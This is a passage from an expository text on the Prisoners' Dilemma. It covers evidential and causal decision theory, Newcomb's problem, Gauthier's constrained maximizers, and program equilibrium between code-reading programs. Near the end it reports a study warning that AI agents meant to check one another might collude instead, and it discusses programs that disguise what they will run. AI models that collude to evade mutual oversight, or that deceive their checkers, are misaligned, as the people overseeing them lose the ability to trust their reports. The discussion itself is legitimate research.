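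Suppose *q* is 0.9 and Tanya thinks she is as likely to confess as to stay silent. She should then put *p* at one half, so her gain from confessing is 1.5. As she decides to confess, she becomes more confident that Cinque will too. Her *p* falls to 0.1, but she still gains 1.1 by confessing. She now expects a payoff of 1.4, and knows that someone who stayed silent in her place could expect 2.7. A causal theorist accepts both figures, but replies that the silent player does well because her partner stays silent, and would have done even better by confessing.

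Hofstadter denies that his argument involves any magic. He would cooperate even if sealed envelopes containing the other players' answers were already on the table. A player who corrects her answer to the division problem from 49 to 39 changes her belief about the numbers in the other envelopes, not the numbers themselves. This is a good answer to the charge of backward causation, but it doesn't answer the causal theorist's objection that a player earns more by defecting, whatever the envelopes contain.

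He also argues that choosing to defect undermines the reasons for defecting. That is true for a player who hopes to exploit a partner who cooperates, since her own defection suggests that her partner is defecting too. But she also does better by defecting if her partner defects, and that reason holds however alike the two players are.

Collins sides with the causal theorists. He objects that the calculation of the 71% threshold falsely assumes that one prisoner's decision is conditional on the other's, when the two are causally independent. This objection goes too far, because causally independent events can still be evidence of each other. If two distant counties had voted alike in many elections, an early result from one would help predict the result in the other, even though neither influenced the other's voters. The calculation requires only this kind of link. The two theories disagree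 about whether Tanya should act on it.

The philosopher Leslie (1991) thinks that people should stay silent, at least if their partner is a perfect double. If a double in another half of the universe does everything Leslie does, he can bring about the death of a bird there by throwing a stone here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as real causation for getting things done. The causal theorist advises a player to confess if the partner stays silent, but a perfect double will never stay silent when the player confesses. An ordinary accomplice might, so Leslie's argument no longer guarantees that both players will make the same choice.

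The two theories agree that Tanya should confess once she learns what Cinque has done, because her own move is then no longer evidence about his. A selfish player who follows the evidential theory would therefore confess if she knew her partner's move, whichever it was, but might stay silent if she didn't know it. Shafir and Tversky found this pattern in some of their participants' choices. Some of those participants may have reasoned this way, but this reasoning cannot explain why people made similar choices about a gamble with no partner.

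### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have the same disagreement over *Newcomb's problem*, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A player can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if he predicted that the player would take it alone. Otherwise, he has left it empty. Players who take only the opaque box usually get $1 million, but whatever that box contains, taking both brings $1,000 more.

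In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that each prisoner faces Newcomb's problem. He replaced the prison sentences with money. Each player may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1 million if and only if the *other* player leaves the $1,000. T is $1,001,000, R is $1,000,000, P is $1,000 and S is nothing, which makes the game a Prisoners' Dilemma. The only difference from Newcomb's problem is that the million depends on the other player's choice instead of on a prediction.

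Lewis removes this difference in stages. The prediction only has to be something the player cannot affect, so it could also come during or after the choice. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, as long as the million depends on some process that could justify one. One such process is to put a replica of the player in the same situation and watch what it does. The replica can be imperfect, and the easiest one to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

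With these payoffs, the other prisoner can be a very poor replica, because *q* only has to exceed 0.5005. Lewis concluded that Newcomb problems, which some philosophers had dismissed as too strange to matter, are common in real life. How common they are depends on the payoffs. Badici points out that if the opaque box could hold only $1,100 instead of a million, the threshold would be 0.9545. When players are less alike than the threshold requires, both theories recommend confession.

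The equivalence does not settle what a prisoner should do. Lewis would take both boxes however reliable the predictor was, and would confess however alike the prisoners were. He argued that people who would take one box because the predictor is reliable should also stay silent when their partner is sufficiently like them.

### Whether it is still a Prisoners' Dilemma

In his review of Robert Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Binmore calls the argument for silence the "Symmetry Fallacy". Sasidevan and Sinha summarise his objection as being that the argument restricts the players to the main diagonal of the payoff table, where both make the same move, and so turns two decisions into one collective decision. If Tanya could choose between those two cells, she would be right to choose silence, but she would also be choosing for Cinque, and the game would no longer be a Prisoners' Dilemma.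 If all four cells are possible, confessing is dominant.

Binmore recalls that his mother used to ask, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" He would silently object that he was not everybody, and that what would happen if everybody behaved like him didn't matter if his behaviour wasn't going to affect anyone else's. He finds the same mistake in Spinoza, who argued that if reason recommended treachery to a man in danger of death, it would recommend treachery to all men.

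Spinoza's premise is true of the prisoners, since a choice that is rational for Tanya is also rational for Cinque. But that choice may be to confess, as it is for two players who follow the dominance argument. Schmidt-Petri notes that the symmetry of the game is enough to make payoff-maximising players behave alike. Hofstadter needs the further premise that the rational move is the one that would be best if everyone made it, and Binmore denies this.

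Sasidevan and Sinha try to avoid the objection by letting the players randomise, so they may make different moves. But both must still use the same probability, which restricts them in much the same way. In the running example the probability is 1, so they are back on the diagonal. An evidential theorist has the better reply that *q* can be below 1. If *q* is 0.9, the players have a one-in-ten chance of choosing differently, yet silence still has the higher expected payoff. Against this version, Binmore would have to rely on the causal argument.

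Several philosophers also deny that the prisoners face Newcomb's problem, including Susan Hurley (1991) and Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*. José Luis Bermúdez argues that Lewis's equivalence holds only if the players are confident that they are good replicas of each other, and that such players could not believe they were in a Prisoners' Dilemma because they would regard two of the four outcomes as practically impossible. Badici replies that Lewis never required such confidence. He seems to be right, because a player with a *q* of 0.51 is above Lewis's threshold but should expect to differ from her partner almost half the time.

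Bermúdez's other reason is that the predictor is not really a player. A prisoner has to reason about someone who pursues his own interests and reasons about her in turn, whereas the predictor has no stake in the outcome. Badici answers that a predictor presumably wants to be right. That may make him a player, but his aims are very different from those of an accomplice who wants to go free. The difference matters to a prisoner trying to work out what the other will do, but it matters less to the dispute between evidential and causal theorists, which can arise whenever a choice is evidence of something it does not affect.

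### A belief that could change a selfish player's choice

If evidential theorists are right, something other than the payoffs can change what a selfish player does. Suppose Tanya discovers that Cinque reasons much as she does, and her *q* rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Her expected payoff rises from 1.8 to 2.4 for silence and falls from 2.6 to 1.8 for confession. She therefore switches to silence, although none of the four payoffs has changed. A shared childhood could have this effect if she took it as a sign that they think alike.

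On the causal view, the same discovery may change her *p* but cannot change her choice, because her gain from confessing is positive for every *p*. The proof assumed that Cinque's choice does not vary with Tanya's. Causal theorists think this assumption holds as long as neither player affects the other, while evidential theorists think it fails whenever one choice is a sign of the other.

More recently, Bonanno and others have used logics of conditional statements to set out the arguments for both moves more precisely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this work has revealed some subtle assumptions about rationality, but both views still have committed supporters. Fourny (2017) associates taking both boxes with Nash's framework, in which a player's choice is independent of the past, and taking one box with a non-Nashian alternative.

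In 2020 Fourny published a method that extends superrationality to games in which the players have different payoffs. It starts with what the players would get if each chose the move with the better worst case. In the running example, both would confess and get 1. The method then keeps only the outcomes that are at least as good as this for both players and better for at least one, which leaves only mutual silence. A causal theorist could accept every step and still ask why Tanya should stay silent when she would get more by confessing.

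### Similar strangers and real twins

The psychologist Ilan Fischer predicts that people will cooperate when they feel more similar to the other player than the game's threshold requires. The table shows how often 215 university students cooperated in an experiment where both the threshold and the players' sense of similarity varied.

| Threshold | Low similarity | High similarity |
|---|---|---|
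| 0.63 | 33% | 59% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 34% |

As the theory predicts, students cooperated more when they felt more similar to the other player and when the threshold was lower. In another comparison, greater similarity raised cooperation from 67% to 80% in a game with a lower threshold and from 40% to 70% in one with a higher threshold.

These results show that a sense of similarity affects cooperation, but they don't show that selfish players treated their own choices as evidence of what their partners would do. People may care more about others who resemble them, or expect them to follow the same norms. The effect of the threshold also has more than one possible explanation, because a larger R − P lowers the threshold but also makes cooperation more attractive to anyone who cares about the partner's payoff.

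Evidence from real twins is even harder to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing research by Segal and Hershberger, reports that twins are more likely to cooperate with each other than strangers are, but that nothing suggests they do so because of the replica argument. Twins usually care about each other and expect to meet again, so they are neither selfish players nor playing a one-shot game.

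An experimenter could separate these motives by telling some participants that a very similar partner had already cooperated. Selfish players who had been treating their own choice as evidence of their partner's would then defect, because they would already know what the partner had done. Those who cooperated out of affection would have no reason to stop.

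## Programs that read each other before choosing

Two players can also link their moves by choosing rules instead of moves, so that each player's move depends on what the other has chosen. The payoffs stay at 5, 3, 1 and 0, but the players have more options. Nigel Howard, probably the first person to study such rules systematically, called the enlarged games *metagames*.

### Rules about rules

When the prisoners chose in sequence, Cinque had four plans, one of which was to copy Tanya. In Howard's next metagame, Tanya chooses a reply to each of these plans, which gives her 16 possible rules. Suppose her rule is to stay silent if Cinque plans to copy her and to confess otherwise.

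| Cinque's plan | Tanya's reply | Cinque's move | Payoffs (Tanya, Cinque) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy her | Silence | Silence | 3, 3 |
| Stay silent whatever she does | Confession | Silence | 5, 0 |
| Confess whatever she does | Confession | Confession | 1, 1 |
| Do the opposite | Confession | Silence | 5, 0 |

Cinque does best by copying her. Tanya can't improve on her rule, because against a player who copies her she gets 3 from silence and 1 from confession. So these rules form a Nash equilibrium in which both stay silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every metagame above this level also has an equilibrium that gives each player R. Mutual confession remains an equilibrium.

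Nigel Howard's *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames* (1976) describes its solution as "descriptive, not normative". Robinson had objected in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma* (1975) that metagames leave the paradox of rationality unsolved, since both players still do better if both play irrationally. The two positions are compatible because Howard found a stable pair of rules, but a prisoner alone in a cell still needs a reason to follow either rule.

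The players would also have to settle who copies and who replies. If both copy, their rules allow either mutual silence or mutual confession. If one copies and the other does the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both rules. Another question, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is why either player should expect the other to carry out a rule when the other could gain by ignoring it, as Cinque could when he moved second.

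### A disposition that others can see

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that rational people would keep to such a rule. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he contrasted two kinds of people. A *straightforward maximizer* always chooses the act with the highest payoff. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with people who will cooperate in return, and defects against everyone else. If others can see which kind a person is, constrained maximizers get 3 from each other, while a straightforward maximizer gets only 1 because nobody will cooperate with them.

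Nobody is completely transparent, so Gauthier assumed only that people are "translucent". Let *f* be the fraction of people who are constrained maximizers, *m* the chance that two of them recognise each other, and *e* the chance that a straightforward maximizer fools one. If two constrained maximizers who fail to recognise each other both confess, the expected payoffs in the running example are:

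- Constrained maximizer: 1 + 2*fm* − (1 − *f*)*e*
- Straightforward maximizer: 1 + 4*fe*

With *f* at one half, *m* at 0.9 and *e* at 0.2, the constrained maximizer's expected payoff is 1.8 and the straightforward maximizer's is 1.4. If *e* rises to 0.4, the expected payoffs become 1.7 and 1.8, so constraint is no longer the better choice. Constraint is better when *m*/*e* is above (1 + 3*f*)/(2*f*). Even when almost everyone is a constrained maximizer, this requires them to be more than twice as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled. When only a tenth of people are constrained, the ratio must be above 6.5.

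These formulas omit the case where one constrained maximizer recognises the other but is not recognised, and so is the only one to stay silent. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, added such accidental exploitation to the model. He also argued that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers, because nobody can take *f* as given when everyone is choosing a disposition at once.

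In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) raises a more basic objection. A selfish player does best by looking like a constrained maximizer and then confessing, which brings 5 instead of 3. Binmore calls the belief that people can reliably read each other's dispositions the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy" and says that any newspaper contains accounts of successful deceit. He adds that Darwin considered at length whether facial expressions could reveal such dispositions, and rejected the idea for much the same reasons as game theorists.

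Gauthier could accept that many people are hard to read, since his argument requires only enough translucency. He answers the rest of the objection by arguing that an act is rational if it follows from a disposition that it was best for the agent to adopt, whereas the usual view is that an act is rational if it brings the agent the most. A constrained maximizer who has found a willing partner therefore acts rationally by staying silent, although confessing would bring a higher payoff. In *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gauthier (2015) still rejected Binmore's view that it is rational for both players to defect.

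The philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) tested Gauthier's principle on a person who has made himself ignore threats. This disposition once saved his life, but now somebody threatens to blow him up unless he hands over a coconut. If the past benefit outweighs the future cost, the principle implies that it is rational to keep the coconut and die. Parfit grants that the view has some appeal for promises, where people who have gained from being trustworthy may think it rational to keep their word. But the coconut case seems to show only a disposition that is no longer useful, and a selfish prisoner's disposition to cooperate also stops being useful once the partner can no longer respond to it.

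Gauthier's reply would therefore help only a player who has to act as the disposition requires when the time comes to choose. A computer program is such a player, because the code that the other side reads is also the code that determines its move.

### A program that recognises itself

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing silence or confession. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), J. V. Howard credits Binmore with suggesting games between players who have their code numbers written on their foreheads. Howard's program stays silent if the other program's text is the same as its own, and otherwise confesses. R. P. McAfee had independently reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article.

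A program cannot recognise itself by containing a complete copy of its own text, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Howard avoided this by writing a set of instructions and then repeating them once in quotation marks. The instructions check that the other program's text consists of the quoted passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks, so only an identical text passes. He included a working version in BASIC.

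Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, made the idea into a general theory, using the fact that a computer can treat a program both as instructions to run and as a file to compare with other files. Here are the payoffs for three simple programs in the running example:

| Tanya's program | Cinque's: matching | Cinque's: always confess | Cinque's: always silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
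| **Always confess** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **Always silent** | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

If both submit the matching program, both stay silent and get 3. If Tanya submits anything else, the texts differ and Cinque's program confesses. Tanya then gets 1 if her program confesses and 0 if it stays silent. Either way she gets less than 3, so the pair of matching programs is an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz calls a *program equilibrium*.

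Tanya can submit the matching program with little trust in Cinque. Against each of the three programs in the table, it does at least as well as the program that always confesses. It does better if there is any chance that Cinque has submitted the same text.

J. V. Howard imagined a tournament with five copies of each of these two programs, in which every copy plays every other copy once for payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each copy of the program that always confesses would score 9 points, and each copy of the matching program would score 13.

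He also considered the objection that two identical programs are really one player and so do not face a genuine Prisoners' Dilemma. He answered that programs could compare only the part that handles the dilemma and differ in everything else. One can even write two programs that cooperate with each other but not with their own copies. Unlike the replicas, those two cannot be cooperating only because they are alike.

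### Why one extra space matters

If a player adds a few spaces to the matching program and adjusts the quoted part to fit, the new program also recognises copies of itself. But when it plays against the old version, each program finds that the other's text differs from its own and confesses, so both players get 1. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) makes the same point about adding a comment that doesn't change what the program does. In practice, players would have to agree on every character beforehand to cooperate this way.

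*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that use proofs instead of matching. Such a program searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will stay silent against it. If it finds one, it stays silent, and otherwise it confesses. As long as the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the program never stays silent against one that confesses, so no opponent can get more than 3 from it.

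When this program plays its own copy, the reasoning seems circular, because each can stay silent only after finding a proof that the other will. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 resolves this problem. It states that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that the program stays silent against its copy. If a short enough proof exists, the program will find it and stay silent, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this from the program's text, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement. Both programs then find a proof and stay silent. Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but later researchers, including Andrew Critch, extended the result to programs with a limited search, provided the limit is large enough.

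Small differences between such programs can still matter a great deal. One program stays silent unless it can prove that the other will confess. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved the open problem of what happens when it plays against the one that confesses unless it can prove that the other will stay silent. Swapping "silence" and "confession" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. The program that needs a proof of silence never stays silent when the other confesses, so it confesses and gets 5, while the other stays silent and gets 0. They also checked this result by computer.

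### Running the other program

Proofs about a large, opaque program may be impossible to find. A program can instead simulate its opponent to see what it does, but two programs that both do this will simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that, with a small probability *ε*, stays silent without simulating the opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's move against it and copies that move. When two copies meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them stays silent without simulating its opponent. Every program further up the chain copies that silence, so both players get 3. If *ε* is 5%, a program runs an average of 19 nested simulations before it moves.

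Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. His program does the same in a single round, with simulations in place of earlier rounds. An opponent that always confesses gets 5 with probability *ε* and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4*ε*, or 1.2 when *ε* is 5%. In the running example, an opponent that stays silent only some of the time cannot do better than one that always stays silent, as long as *ε* is no more than one third.

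This program's choice doesn't depend on how the other's code is worded, so extra spaces do no harm. But with three players, each simulation would start almost two more on average, and the process might never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that they all run the same number of layers of simulation. They also proved that simulation without shared random numbers cannot produce every outcome that exact matching can.

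Numerical settings, like program text and simulations, can make one player's behaviour depend on the other's design. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) let players adjust settings that can influence both players' moves. They found an exact level of influence above which players who selfishly adjust their own settings move towards cooperation instead of defection.

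The running example shows why there is such a threshold. Suppose a small change in Tanya's settings raises her own chance of silence by one percentage point and Cinque's by *c* points. If both currently confess, she loses P − S = 1 for each point of her own silence and gains T − P = 4 for each point of his, so she benefits if *c* is above one quarter. If both are almost certain to stay silent, she loses 2 and gains 3 per point, so *c* must be above two thirds. If *c* lies between these values, the two players will start to cooperate but stop partway.

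### Programs that can be disguised

All these results depend on each program having access to what will actually determine the other's move. If Tanya could show Cinque one program and run another, she would show the matching program and run one that confesses. A program that could detect when it was being simulated would stay silent in the simulation and confess in the real game.

Duclaux and colleagues call a deviation *undetectable* if a player can replace any program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move. They proved that if both players can always do this, equilibria in which neither player randomises have the same outcomes as in the original game. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, for example, if both programs stayed silent, Tanya could substitute a lookalike that confesses. Cinque's program would not detect the change and would stay silent, so Tanya would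 get 5. Mutual silence therefore cannot be an equilibrium.

This states Binmore's objection to Gauthier precisely. It also shows that Gauthier needed a person who changed their mind about cooperating to look different to their partner. Partial visibility can be enough. In simulations of the dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged as more successful programs became more common. They regard this as a danger because AI agents that are supposed to check one another might collude instead.

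Someone also has to make sure that the program Cinque's side reads is the one that runs. Like the escrow agent who holds the prisoners' payments, whoever runs the programs must be honest or have a reason to act honestly.

### Whether this is still the Prisoners' Dilemma

The matching program leaves all four payoffs unchanged. But Tanya can no longer move from mutual silence to confessing alone, because any program that would confess makes Cinque's program confess too. She can get 3 from mutual silence or at most 1 otherwise. Selfish players can therefore cooperate without any change in the payoffs, so the claim that "only payoffs can alter play" is too strong. A correct version is that play changes only if the payoffs or the available moves change.

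A defender of the original claim can reply that two players who bind themselves to programs are no longer playing the Prisoners' Dilemma. Tennenholtz describes a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs, and Oesterheld calls that an "alternative game". Always confessing is not strictly dominant in that game, so the proof that both players confess doesn't apply. Program equilibrium also doesn't depend on any new principle of rationality. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) attributes the difference to credible commitments, which players can make when they inspect each other's code but not in the ordinary game.

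The reply is correct and settles most of the dispute. Defenders of the dominance argument are right that program equilibrium gives a selfish player no reason to stay silent when silence and confession are the only moves. But two selfish players can cooperate without a fine, a payment or any concern for each other if each can make a choice that the other sees and that neither can take back. Adding such a move doesn't count as changing the payoffs, since the four outcomes have the same payoffs as before, so the original wording is still wrong.

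Habit and shared history can also matter again when players submit programs. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing or randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least what the others cannot prevent them from getting. In the running example that minimum is 1. The players could both submit a program that has Cinque stay silent while Tanya tosses a coin to decide whether to confess, which gives her 4 on average and him 1.5. If either changes the text, the other's program confesses, and whoever changed it gets at most 1. Tanya prefers this program to the simple matching one, and Cinque prefers a version with the roles reversed. If each submits their own favourite, the texts differ and both confess. The payoffs do not determine which text they should choose, so an earlier agreement or a well-known standard program could decide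 it, much as Schelling's respondents chose Grand Central because they were used to arriving by train.
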